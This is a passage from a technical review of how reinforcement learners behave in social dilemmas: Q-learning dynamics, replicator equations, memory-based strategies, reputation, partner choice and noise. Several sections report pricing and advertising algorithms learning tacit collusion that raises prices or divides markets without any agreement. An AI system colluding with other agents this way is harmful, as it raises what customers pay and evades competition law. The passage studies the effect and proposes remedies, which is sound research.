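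The evidence that coupling persists in this case is numerical. On a path that Banchio and Mantegazza examined, both agents' estimates for cooperating and defecting were close to equal more than 90% of the time. The formula for the share of time spent cooperating also fit their simulated learners reasonably well, even though it assumes equal starts. The formula therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the long-run average, but it doesn't predict when a particular pair will switch.

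Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, had already described cooperation between unequal learners. They classified two-player, two-action games by whether epsilon-greedy learners with infinitely small steps converge. If a player has a dominant action and no outcome gives both players more than the Nash equilibrium, the learners converge to that equilibrium. If some outcome is better for both, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they may converge to defection or keep switching indefinitely. For some starting values, they earn more on average than at the equilibrium.

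In this account, the agents take turns having the advantage. Cooperation gives way to open conflict, one agent then exploits the other, and the exploited agent eventually rebels. The pair then either returns to cooperation or falls into lasting mutual defection. The symmetric equation leaves out exploitation because it makes both agents switch at once, but it gives an explicit threshold. For the Prisoner's Dilemma that Wunder and colleagues used, the threshold is 0.42. That game's payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, which are those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 after adding 1 to each.

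Wunder and colleagues also tested an algorithm that gradually shifts its policy toward higher reward, and it converged to defection in the same game. The Q-learners' irregular pattern persisted at every learning rate, so Wunder and colleagues concluded that it is intrinsic to Q-learning. Later work traced the pattern more specifically to the unequal speeds at which these learners update their estimates.

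### Equal update speeds restore defection

If an agent updates both estimates at the same speed, cooperation in the donation game cannot last. Let D be the agent's estimate for defecting minus its estimate for cooperating. A change in the partner's behaviour raises or lowers the rewards of both actions by the same amount, so it cancels out of the difference, leaving:

dD/dt = α(c − D)

D therefore approaches c from any start, and the agent ends up preferring defection whatever its partner does.

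Banchio and Mantegazza prove a more general version. In any game where every player has a dominant strategy, a learner that updates all its estimates equally fast learns its dominant strategy. The other players can use any algorithms, as long as each of their actions keeps some minimum probability. They also prove that in every Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical learners with the same starting estimates have a cooperative pseudo-steady state for some range of unequal update speeds. Exploration sets these speeds. At ε = 0.1, an agent updates the estimate for its preferred action 19 times as often as the estimate for the other action.

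An agent could equalize the speeds by choosing at random in every round, but then it would never use what it learned. A more practical method is to also update the action not taken, as some of the learners in the previous section do. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning also meets the condition when steps are small and its constant β is at most ε/2.

If one agent in a cooperating pair starts to update both estimates equally, it learns to defect. Its epsilon-greedy partner then faces a steady defector and learns to defect too. With b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, each agent's average payoff falls from 0.89 to 0.05. A developer who corrects the unequal updating in one agent may therefore make that agent worse off in the long run, so competition between developers will not necessarily remove this error.

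The cooperation also depends on both agents continuing to learn. If an operator stopped learning and exploration at a random moment in this example, there would be about a 94% chance that both agents preferred cooperation. They would then cooperate in every later round, even with a partner that always defects.

### Price collusion or a learning error

Price competition can have the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one example from *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, two firms with no costs each charge either 0.5 or 2. Total demand is 3 minus the lower price. Customers buy only from the cheaper firm, or equally from both if the prices match. Each firm earns 1 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low one. A firm that undercuts the other earns 1.25, and its rival earns nothing. The low price is dominant, but two epsilon-greedy learners can keep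 returning to the high price. Balancing the estimates as before gives an exploration threshold of about 0.27.

Banchio and Mantegazza use this mechanism to explain earlier simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in which firms with a unit cost of 2 chose among 100 prices between 0.01 and 10. Firms that updated only the estimate for the price they had charged learned to charge more than the competitive price. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if firms update every estimate equally fast and explore rarely, the price ends at 2.03 or 2.13, the two lowest prices above cost.

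Coupling can also lead learners to divide a market. In another of Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, two advertisers chose which of three search keywords to bid on. Bidding on all three was the dominant strategy, and more than half of the 50 runs ended that way. But in 18 others, each advertiser learned to stay out of the auction for its rival's brand name, which raised their expected payoffs from 0.3 to 0.6 per round.

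Banchio and Mantegazza argue that this behaviour is a form of collusion. From the outside, it looks like a cartel whose members cannot observe each other perfectly and sometimes fall into price wars. But the programs make no agreement, do not monitor each other and have no punishment strategy. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that this is a problem for regulators because US law has tried for more than a century to keep prices fair by banning secret deals between sellers.

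Geng and colleagues consider the same state an artefact, sustained by insufficient exploration and biased estimates while defection remains the better action. They instead study mechanisms that make cooperation itself more profitable. Calvano and colleagues, whose simulations of pricing algorithms started much of this debate, had likewise warned that high prices alone might only show that an algorithm is badly designed, so they looked for evidence in the strategies the programs had learned.

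Collusion can also depend on how agents explore. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) describes a result by Abada and Lambin in which collusion between pricing programs disappeared when they explored by trying the equilibrium price instead of a random one.

Carissimo and colleagues studied a traffic game in which many drivers choose among three routes. One route is always at least as fast for an individual driver, but if every driver takes it, each trip takes 2 units of time. If the drivers split evenly between the other two routes, each trip takes 1.5. Identical epsilon-greedy learners went through cycles in which their average travel time was below 2. But an individual driver could shorten its own trips by learning more slowly than the others. When each designer chose the settings best for its own driver, the drivers ended up with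 different settings and cooperated little or not at all.

This is the opposite of the two-agent example above, where an agent did worse by learning correctly. With only two agents, each soon responds to a change in the other. In a large population, one driver has little effect on the rest and can benefit from their cooperation. If developers can choose their own learning rules, coupling should therefore last longer in a market with two sellers than in one with many.

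Programs that ignore the future can collude for reasons other than rare exploration. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) proves that a broad class of gradient-based learners in a model of a trading market enter a collusive region in finite time and stay there, even if each one maximizes only its expected gain in the next period. In that market, a steady rise in the price is jointly profitable for the traders when their combined inventory is not zero, and more exploration would not remove that incentive.

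For epsilon-greedy learners, the two descriptions are compatible, because an error in the agents' estimates causes the cooperation and the cooperation raises the price customers pay. This cause suggests a remedy, and Banchio and Mantegazza propose that a market's organizer give each agent enough information to work out what its other options would have earned. In an auction for a single item, the organizer can do this by telling each bidder the lowest bid that would have won, as Google already does in its auctions for display advertising.

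## Including memory, changing states and choice of partner

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent's action cannot affect how its partner acts next. If agents remember even one earlier round, an agent that defects now can lead its partner to defect later. The agents then learn how to respond to a history, for example by cooperating only if both cooperated last time. A forecast that still uses the one-shot payoff table therefore models a different game from the one the agents are playing.

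Two strategies are enough to change the prediction of defection. Grim Trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever. Always Defect never cooperates. The table gives their discounted payoffs in the donation game, multiplied by 1 − γ to put them on the same scale as one-round payoffs.

| Payoff to | against Grim Trigger | against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim Trigger | b − c | −(1 − γ)c |
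| Always Defect | (1 − γ)b | 0 |

If γ is above c/b, Grim Trigger earns more against Grim Trigger than Always Defect does, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Under the replicator equation, Grim Trigger then spreads if its starting share is above (1 − γ)c / [γ(b − c)]. With b = 5 and c = 1, that threshold is 58% at γ = 0.3 and 2.8% at γ = 0.9.

### A replicator equation for each situation

Agents can also learn what to do in each situation separately. An agent that remembers one round distinguishes four situations: both agents cooperated, only it cooperated, only its partner cooperated, or neither did. It has two possible actions in each situation, so there are 16 deterministic strategies.

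Geng and colleagues derive an equation for agents that use actor-critic learning. Such an agent keeps a policy (the actor) and estimates of what each action is worth (the critic), and it shifts its policy towards actions with above-average estimates. For action a after observation o, the equation is:

dx(o, a)/dt = (α/τ) x(o, a) [ Q(o, a) − Σ x(o, a′) Q(o, a′) ]

Here x(o, a) is the probability of taking action a given observation o, α is the actor's learning rate and τ is the temperature of its policy. Q(o, a) is the expected discounted return from taking that action once and then following the current policy, given the other agents' current policies. This is the replicator equation with a separate set of shares for each observation and long-run returns in place of immediate payoffs.

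The derivation assumes that the critic learns much faster than the actor, so its estimates are accurate for the policies currently in use. It also assumes that the environment settles into its long-run pattern even faster than the critic learns. If the actor changes too quickly, the critic's estimates lag behind and the moving-target problem returns.

The equation gives a simple test of whether a set of strategies is stable. For each agent and each observation, one calculates the return from every action, assuming that all agents follow their strategies afterwards. If the prescribed action always has a strictly higher return than every alternative, the strategies form a stable rest point. This is because, when agents almost always follow their strategies, the probability of any other action changes in proportion to its return minus the prescribed action's return. That difference is negative,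 so deviations die out.

Geng and colleagues prove that the same test works for epsilon-greedy Q-learners if the returns account for exploration. They also show that if any alternative to the tested strategies is strictly better, those strategies are not the learners' preferred actions at any ordinary rest point. The test does not cover the cooperative state in the previous section, where the Q-values for cooperating and defecting are equal.

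Always Defect passes the test at every discount factor, because a player who cooperates with a partner that always defects loses c and gains nothing. Memory therefore adds stable cooperative outcomes to the game without removing the defecting one, and anyone forecasting the outcome has to work out which basin of attraction the learners start in.

### Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and Grim Trigger

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, also called Pavlov, cooperates if both players took the same action in the last round and defects if they took different ones. Suppose two agents that follow it have just cooperated. If one defects, it gets b in that round, but the players' actions now differ, so both defect in the next round and get 0. After that mutual defection, both cooperate again. Only two rounds differ between following the strategy and deviating once:

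- following it yields (b − c) + γ(b − c)
- defecting once yields b + 0

Following the strategy is better if γ(b − c) is greater than c, or:

γ > c/(b − c)

The same comparison applies after mutual defection. After a round in which the actions differed, the strategy prescribes defection. Cooperating instead would lower the payoff by c and delay the return to mutual cooperation by a round, so this case adds no further condition.

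Grim Trigger needs only γ > c/b, as above, because a single defection ends cooperation permanently. With b = 5 and c = 1, the thresholds are 0.25 for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and 0.2 for Grim Trigger. With b = 2 and c = 1, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is never stable because one round of lost cooperation is too small a punishment, but Grim Trigger is stable when γ > 0.5.

These thresholds assume that exploration is very rare. Geng and colleagues also give exact conditions for any exploration rate ε, which for b = 5 and c = 1 work out as follows:

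| Exploration rate ε | Grim Trigger is stable for γ | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is stable for γ |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | above 0.20 | above 0.25 |
| 0.01 | from 0.203 to 0.985 | above 0.256 |
| 0.1 | from 0.234 to 0.889 | above 0.317 |

Exploration also sets an upper limit on how patient agents can be for Grim Trigger to pass the test. After a random defection ends cooperation, two Grim Trigger players resume it only if both happen to cooperate in the same round. A very patient agent would do better to keep cooperating until its partner does so by chance, so defecting is no longer its best response and Grim Trigger fails. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift recovers from an accidental defection in two rounds.

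Geng and colleagues simulated epsilon-greedy Q-learners in this game 100 times. The discount factor was 0.999, exploration fell from 1 to 0.01, and the agents initially preferred defection after every history. Random variation in their samples helped the agents leave defection, and they moved to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. This fits the exact conditions, since the discount factor was above 0.985, the upper limit for Grim Trigger at the final exploration rate.

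The result does not carry over to every Prisoner's Dilemma. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked all 16 strategies for general payoffs. Only Always Defect, Grim Trigger and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift can be equilibria in which both players use the same strategy, apart from exact ties. If T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection, the conditions are:

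- Win-Stay, Lose-Shift: γ > (T − R)/(R − P)
- Grim Trigger: γ > (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used in earlier sections, the threshold is 1 for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and 0.5 for Grim Trigger. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is never stable in that game, because defecting once gains 2 immediately and loses 2 a round later, and any discounting makes the loss smaller than the gain. Grim Trigger is the only stable cooperative strategy of this kind, and exploration easily disrupts it.

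A learner may also lack the data to discover that Grim Trigger is a poor response. Usui and Ueda trained a Q-learner against a fixed Grim Trigger partner in a game with payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0. At γ = 0.2, below the threshold of 0.4, the best response is to always defect, but the learner adopted Grim Trigger. After one defection the partner never cooperated again, so the learner could defect against a cooperating partner only once per run and hardly updated its estimate of that action's value. When they made the partner choose the wrong action 1% of the time, cooperation could resume, and the learner found the better strategy.

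### Why Tit-for-Tat does not last

Tit-for-Tat, which copies the partner's last action, is probably the best-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is not a rest point for these learners. In the donation game, cooperating with a Tit-for-Tat partner lowers a learner's payoff by c now and raises it by b in the next round, whatever happened before. The best response is therefore to cooperate after every history if γb is greater than c, and to defect after every history if it is smaller. Neither response is Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates after some histories and defects after others.

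Usui and Ueda explain the problem by following two Tit-for-Tat players after a single defection. Each copies the other's last move, so they take turns exploiting each other forever. If the player whose turn it is to retaliate cooperates instead, both return to mutual cooperation, which gives a higher payoff if they are patient enough. An agent that learns this becomes an unconditional cooperator. Its partner can then gain by defecting, so unconditional cooperation is not stable either.

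In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a learner facing Tit-for-Tat can also alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5 and 0 in turn. By Usui and Ueda's formulas, this is the best response when γ is between 1/4 and 2/3. The learner should always cooperate if γ is higher and always defect if it is lower.

Tit-for-Tat can still matter as a temporary stage. Geng and colleagues also studied a population of agents that learn which of 100 strategies to use. Each strategy is defined by its probabilities of cooperating after a partner's cooperation and after a partner's defection. The ordinary replicator equation applies here, with each strategy's long-run average payoff in the table. Starting from an even mix, with b = 5 and c = 1, the population moved to near-constant defection, then to a strategy close to Tit-for-Tat, and then to a more generous version that forgives about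 a quarter of defections. It then kept cycling among three strategies, but cooperation stayed close to 100%. A forecast of cooperation can therefore be right even when no single strategy is stable.

### Reputation, changing surroundings and group size

An agent's defection can have later consequences even if its current partner never responds, because other agents may hear of it or it may damage their shared environment. Geng and colleagues apply the same test to these cases. The table gives their conditions for very rare exploration and the values for the games they simulated, with the repeated donation game for comparison.

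| Setting | Strategy | Stable if | In the simulated game |
|---|---|---|---|
| same partner | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | γ > c/(b − c) | γ above 0.25 |
| reputation | cooperate with agents in good standing | γq > c/b | γ above 0.22 |
| two states | cooperate in both | γ > c/(b_A − b_B) | γ above 0.33 |
| groups of k with two states | cooperate in both | k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B) | groups of 3 or 4 |

In the reputation model, agents meet at random and play the donation game. Cooperating gives an agent a good reputation and defecting gives it a bad one. A partner sees this reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good. An agent that defects against a partner in good standing saves c, but its next partner defects in response with probability q, and the agent then loses b. Cooperation is therefore better if γqb is greater than c.

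In this analysis, agents always defect against partners in bad standing and learn only how to treat the others. The restriction matters because, under this simple norm, an agent that punishes a defector also gets a bad reputation. Under eight richer combinations of norm and strategy, known as the leading eight, an agent in good standing can punish one in bad standing without losing its own good standing. Geng and colleagues find that all eight are stable if γ is above c/b and agents see reputations perfectly.

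The two-state game needs no information about other agents. In state A, cooperating gives the partner b_A, and in the degraded state B it gives only b_B. The next state is A if both agents cooperate and B otherwise. If both normally cooperate in either state, an agent that defects once gains c in that round but loses b_A − b_B in the next, which is played in state B. The discounted loss is larger than the gain when γ(b_A − b_B) > c.

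Unconditional cooperation is stable here but not in an ordinary repeated game, because defecting worsens the environment and so lowers the defector's later payoffs, even if its partner does not retaliate. Cooperating in state A but defecting in state B needs only γ > c/b_A to be stable, but this strategy resembles Grim Trigger and has the same weakness. In the simulated game, with b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1, it is unstable at ε = 0.01 if γ is above about 0.985. The simulated learners, whose discount factor was 0.999, consistently learned to cooperate in both states.

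For groups, Geng and colleagues use a public goods game in which k agents can each contribute c. The total grows by a factor r_A in the good state or r_B in the bad one, and all k agents share it equally. The group moves from the good state to the bad one with a probability equal to the fraction of defectors, and it returns to the good state only if every member contributes.

An agent that withholds its contribution in the good state saves c but loses its own share of the return, cr_A/k. It also raises the risk of degradation by 1/k. If the group normally cooperates, degradation lasts one round and costs each member c(r_A − r_B). Contributing is therefore better if:

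c(1 − r_A/k) < γc(r_A − r_B)/k

This simplifies to k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B). Cooperation in the bad state is stable for any group size if γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. Large groups fail because each member has little influence on the shared state. With r_A = 2.8 and r_B = 1.2, the limit on k is about 4.4 even for an agent that values the future almost as much as the present. In simulations with 105 agents, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

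Slower recovery can help a larger group cooperate. If a fully cooperative group recovered with probability 0.5 in each round instead of with certainty, the limit would rise from 4.4 to about 6 under the formula in Geng and colleagues' supplement. Each collapse would last longer, so members would have more reason to avoid causing one.

These simulations show that independent learners can reach the cooperative strategies even when they start by defecting. They are a weaker test of where the thresholds lie, because in the three settings with a minimum discount factor, the simulations used a value far above that minimum.

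### What proofs establish about Q-learners

A proof that cooperation is stable does not show that learners will reach it. Usui and Ueda avoid this question by having the agents take turns. One agent learns its best response to a fixed partner, then the partner learns its best response to that new strategy, and so on. The agents learn separately, but neither faces a changing partner while it learns. The analysis identifies the possible end points whatever the starting values, but not which one the agents reach.

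Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that learners can move from Always Defect to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Their proof requires self-play, in which both players choose their actions from one shared table of Q-values. It also requires suitable starting values, a last round of mutual defection and a discount factor high enough for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift to be an equilibrium.

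Their main example is the shared pool game from the previous section with g = 1.8, where each agent gets 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. At γ = 0.6, permanent mutual defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 9. Alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth 6.5. The value of cooperating after mutual defection has to start between 5 and 6.5, and the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation has to start between 6.5 and 9. This second value must also be higher than the starting value of defecting after mutual defection.

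Without exploration, learning then goes through three phases:

1. Both players defect, and their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 5. Once it drops below the estimate for cooperating, they cooperate after mutual defection.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two outcomes. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 6.5 and eventually drops below the estimate for cooperating.
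3. They now cooperate after both outcomes, which is Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Their estimate for continued cooperation rises towards 9, so they do not switch back.

Bertrand and colleagues give examples where the players fail to reach this strategy because one of the conditions on starting values does not hold. For instance, learners whose starting value for cooperating is below 5 never have a reason to try it.

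The shared table matters just as much. Because both players see the same situation and use the same values, they always choose the same action when neither explores. Neither can exploit the other, so in effect they compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Separately trained agents have different tables and can switch at different times. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the main limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners kept changing strategies but played Win-Stay, Lose-Shift most of the time.

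The guarantee is weaker when players explore. If exploration and the learning rate are small enough, the players with high probability reach either Win-Stay, Lose-Shift or the alternating strategy from phase 2, in which they cooperate only every other round. In simulations, Bertrand and colleagues found no cooperation when players explored in 20% of rounds. Learners that used a neural network instead of a table also reached Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in self-play, after training against a random opponent.

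*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) builds on the folk theorem, a classic result that patient players in a repeated game can sustain a wide range of outcomes by punishing deviations. It proves, without requiring self-play, that separate learners with a long enough memory and a discount factor close to 1 can sustain almost any possible average payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself. The result covers Q-learning and a family of policy-learning rules that includes the replicator equation.

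Q-learners must start with Q-values near those of the equilibrium, and the other learners with policies near it. If their steps are small enough, they will then, with high probability, stay at the equilibrium or converge to equivalent behaviour. How close they have to start is an open question.

The theorem therefore rules out very little. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, any possible pair of average payoffs qualifies if both are above 1. For example, one agent could earn about 4 per round and the other about 1.5 if they alternated between mutual cooperation and the first exploiting the second. A forecaster who knows only that the agents are patient and have long memories cannot use this result to predict whether they will cooperate, defect or settle into lasting exploitation.

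Simulations give some guidance about separate learners that don't start near an equilibrium. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) used the replicator equation for the game between Grim Trigger and Always Defect to predict when pairs of Q-learners with one round of memory would cooperate. Schaefer added up the equation's rate of change across each of its two basins of attraction, one leading to cooperation and the other to defection. The ratio of the cooperation total to the defection total measures how strongly the game favours cooperation.

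Across 150,000 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, each tested with 100 games of a million rounds, cooperative strategies began to appear when this ratio passed a critical value. That value is the product of γ/(1 − γ), the exploration rate and a correction that Schaefer fitted for each learning rate. The boundary was sharp only when the discount factor and the reward for cooperation were well above the minimum for Grim Trigger. When the Q-values started low, the boundary stayed in about the same place, but fewer pairs cooperated beyond it.

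This pattern was fitted to simulations, without a proof. Schaefer also counted strategies as cooperative only if they recovered from mutual defection, which excludes Grim Trigger. Grim Trigger's payoffs therefore predicted when the learners would learn more forgiving strategies, even though they did not adopt Grim Trigger itself.

### Choosing partners

Agents without memory can also learn to cooperate if their actions affect whom they play with. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies a population in which each agent has a single probability of cooperating, x. One agent at a time plays a fixed number of rounds and then updates its policy with REINFORCE. After each round, a rule determines whether the agent keeps its partner or draws a new one at random. The payoffs are those of the donation game with c added to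 each.

The average change in an agent's policy is:

dx/dt = 2αx²(1 − x)² ΔG

ΔG is the difference in total return between cooperating and defecting, added up over the rounds. The factor x(1 − x) from the two-action replicator equation is squared here, so agents with nearly pure policies learn much more slowly. At x = 0.99, the factor is about 1/10,000 instead of 1/100.

Under a rule called Out-for-Tat, partners stay together only if both cooperated. Suppose there are two rounds, and let m and v be the average and the variance of the population's probabilities of cooperating. If an agent defects in the first round, it gets a new partner, which cooperates with probability m on average. If it cooperates, it keeps its partner whenever the partner cooperated too. The partners it keeps are more cooperative than average, which raises the expected chance of cooperation in the second round to m +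 v. Cooperating in the first round therefore gains bv in the second, while cooperating costs c in each round:

ΔG = bv − 2c

Average cooperation rises if v is greater than 2c/b. If all the agents had the same policy, v would be zero and they would gain nothing by choosing partners, because every new partner would be as cooperative as the old one.

The reverse rule, under which partners stay together only if both defected, gives the same formula, because an agent that defects risks keeping an uncooperative partner. If partners always stay together or always separate, ΔG is −2c and the population moves to defection. Always staying together creates a repeated game, but these agents cannot respond to what their partner did, so repetition alone doesn't help cooperation.

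The condition is hard to meet when there are only two rounds. The variance of a probability can't exceed 1/4, so b has to be more than 8c. Russell and colleagues state the requirement as b > 4c, but their formula implies b > 8c. With b = 5 and c = 1, no population meets the condition, although Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is stable in the same game for agents with one round of memory. Longer episodes make cooperation easier to sustain, and Russell and colleagues prove that if the condition holds for two rounds, ΔG is also positive for any larger number.

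If v starts above the threshold, cooperation rises under the averaged equation but does not become universal. As the agents become more alike, the benefit of choosing partners shrinks, and cooperation stops rising when v has fallen to 2c/b.

Russell and colleagues compared their theory with 30 simulations of 1,000 agents, using b = 3, c = 0.1 and two rounds, which put the threshold for v at 0.067. In their main example, v started at 0.05, so the averaged equation predicts that cooperation will initially decline. But under Out-for-Tat and its reverse, the population split into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors. Defection took over under the other two rules.

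A version of the equation that includes the randomness of individual updates matched these results closely. Random updates make the agents' policies differ more, which can provide the variation that cooperation needs. Even when every agent started with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, raising the learning rate was enough to produce a cooperative cluster under Out-for-Tat. If agents start out identical under this rule, defection is therefore a safe prediction only when the learning rate is low.

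## Allowing for noise, unequal learners and chaotic motion

In the partner-selection model, the forecast was defection, but random updates led to partial cooperation. Noise can also move learners with a fixed partner from one basin of attraction to another, so a forecast of where they settle holds only for a limited time. That time depends mainly on how much data goes into each update.

### How long noise takes to move a pair

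When agents update after every batch of B rounds, their sampling error shrinks as 1/√B, but their chance of leaving a basin shrinks exponentially in B. Geng and colleagues derive the rates for epsilon-greedy Q-learners in a Stag Hunt. As before, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, T for defecting alone and P for mutual defection, and S is the payoff for cooperating alone. If exploration is rare, but each batch still includes several tries of both actions, the rates are roughly:

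leaving defection: exp[ −B(P − S)² / (α(R − S)²) ]

leaving cooperation: exp[ −B(R − T)² / (α(T − P)²) ]

A defecting pair rarely tries cooperation, so it estimates the reward for cooperating from few samples, which vary between R and S. The pair leaves defection if luck raises that estimate by about P − S. A cooperating pair rarely tries defection, and it leaves cooperation if luck raises its estimate for defecting by about R − T. The rewards for defecting vary only between T and P.

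Geng and colleagues simulated a game with payoffs R = 4, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. For a defecting pair, the gap is 1 and the spread is 4, so the factor for leaving defection is exp(−0.625B), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹ with batches of 32 and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ with batches of 64. For a cooperating pair, the gap is 2 and the spread is 1, so the factor for leaving cooperation is exp(−40B), which is negligible at either batch size. Noise therefore eventually moves the pair to cooperation, where it stays. In the simulations, which started from defection, the learners switched to cooperation faster with smaller batches and kept defecting with larger ones.

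The formulas are less reliable about how long this takes. They treat the noise as bell-shaped, but cooperating with a defector nearly always yields 0 and occasionally 4. Suppose ε is 0.1, as in the simulations, and γ is 0. If an agent cooperates only once in a batch and receives 4, its estimate for cooperating moves a tenth of the way to 4. Three such batches in a row raise the estimate from 0 to 1.08, above the estimate of 1.05 for defecting. The average wait cannot be longer than the average wait for this one sequence. The table compares that limit with the average wait from Geng and colleagues' fuller formula, which covers any exploration rate.

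| Batch size | Average wait to leave defection, by the formula | Limit set by three lucky batches |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 18 million updates | 230,000 updates |
| 64 | 50 trillion updates | 4 million updates |

With batches of 64, the formula overstates the wait by a factor of at least ten million, so it is more useful for predicting which way noise pushes than how long the push takes. If the average wait is W updates, the chance of leaving within H updates is about 1 − e^(−H/W). For W = 4 million, a run of 100,000 updates has about a 2.5% chance of ending in cooperation.

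Both columns are for self-play, so both sides switch at once. Separate learners should take longer to switch, because the first to do so earns almost nothing until its partner follows.

Noise doesn't always favour cooperation. For rare exploration, the two rates imply that the pair spends more time cooperating if:

(R − T)(R − S) > (P − S)(T − P)

For the payoffs above, the comparison is 8 against 1. If a lone defector gets 3.5 instead of 2 and mutual defection yields 2.5 instead of 1, the comparison becomes 2 against 2.5, and noise favours defection.

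Geng and colleagues also give a simpler rule, that noise favours cooperation when cooperation is risk-dominant (R + S > T + P). Risk dominance is sufficient but not necessary. In the Stag Hunt from earlier sections, with R = 4, S = 1 and T = P = 3, hare is risk-dominant, but noise still favours stag under the full condition, which compares 3 with 0. Boltzmann learners whose temperature rises and then falls end up at hare in the same game. The two kinds of randomness therefore favour opposite outcomes, and a forecaster needs to know which is stronger.

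Large batches help much less if the forecast depends on an unstable rest point. Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011), in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, studied Hawk-Dove, a game in which each player does best by being aggressive against a peaceful partner and peaceful against an aggressive one. Under the replicator equation, two learners that start with the same policy move to a rest point where each is aggressive half the time. With finite batches, chance makes them differ slightly, and the difference grows until one is always aggressive and the other always gives way.

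The time until the split grows only with the logarithm of the batch size. At the learning rate that Realpe-Gomez and colleagues used, their equation implies that making the batch a hundred times larger delays the split by only about 900 updates. A forecast that two learners will share equally because they started equally therefore holds only briefly at any practical batch size.

### Noise in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

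The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has no ordinary cooperative equilibrium that noise could move learners to, but there is one when learners have memory. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, measured how much this matters for epsilon-greedy learners that remember one round. The learners used Expected SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but values the next situation by the agent's average behaviour there instead of its best action.

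Barfuss and Meylahn first removed the noise and ran the deterministic equation from 250 random sets of Q-values. At best, 40–50% of these starts led to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, the strategy that recovers from accidental defections, and only when the learning and exploration rates were below about 0.1. At higher rates, more than half the starts led to Always Defect.

In simulations, the noisy learners had a learning rate of 0.3, an exploration rate of 0.1 and batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds. From 1,000 random starts, more than 80% of pairs reached Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. At that learning rate, a forecaster who relied on the deterministic equation would have predicted defection for most of them.

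Even batches of this size leave some noise, because some situations are rare. If both agents always defect except when exploring, mutual cooperation occurs in 0.25% of rounds. A batch of 4,096 rounds then includes about ten that follow mutual cooperation. The agent cooperates again in about one such round every two batches, so its estimate for continuing to cooperate comes from very little data.

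During the simulations, the share of pairs playing Always Defect or Grim Trigger first rose and then fell, while the share playing Win-Stay, Lose-Shift kept rising. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that noise dislodges pairs from the first two strategies more easily than from the third, but they had no theory of the fluctuations to confirm this. However, cooperation was low at an exploration rate of 0.3, and changing the batch size had no consistent effect across the settings they tried.

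The length of the run affects the result too. Batch learners reached high cooperation after roughly 100,000 steps, while learners that updated every round needed about a million. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that a well-known early experiment by Sandholm and Crites found little cooperation partly because its runs were too short.

### Learners with different speeds or rules

Differences between learners matter little in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. If an agent learns at speed k, its probability of cooperating, x, changes at a rate of −kx(1 − x)(1 + y), where y is its partner's probability of cooperating. This rate is negative at any speed and for any partner, so speed only affects how soon the agent comes to defect. The same holds for any rule that reliably shifts probability towards the action that currently has the higher payoff. Epsilon-greedy Q-learners can be an exception, but only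 because their unequal updates make them misestimate which action that is.

In the Stag Hunt, each agent's better action depends on its partner, so speed can decide the outcome. Take the pair from the first section, in which the first agent starts by hunting stag with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.4. At equal speeds, both end up hunting stag. Now suppose the first agent learns k times as fast as the second. Along any path of the two-player replicator equation, F(x) − kF(y) stays constant, where F(p) = −2 ln p − ln(1 − p). The border between the basins passes through the mixed equilibrium at 2/3, which puts this pair exactly on the border when:

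k = [F(0.9) − F(2/3)] / [F(0.4) − F(2/3)] ≈ 1.39

If the first agent learns more than about 1.4 times as fast as the second, it stops hunting stag before the second hunts it reliably, and both end up hunting hare. Two developers who choose step sizes of 0.001 and 0.0015 could produce such a pair even if they use the same algorithm.

This can only happen if the agents start on opposite sides of 2/3. If both start above it, both move towards stag, whatever their speeds. The problem also doesn't arise when a single well-mixed population plays the Stag Hunt. *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* (Golman and Page, 2009) compares the replicator equation with best-response learning, in which agents gradually switch to the action with the highest current payoff. In symmetric games with two actions, the two rules have identical basins and differ only in speed.

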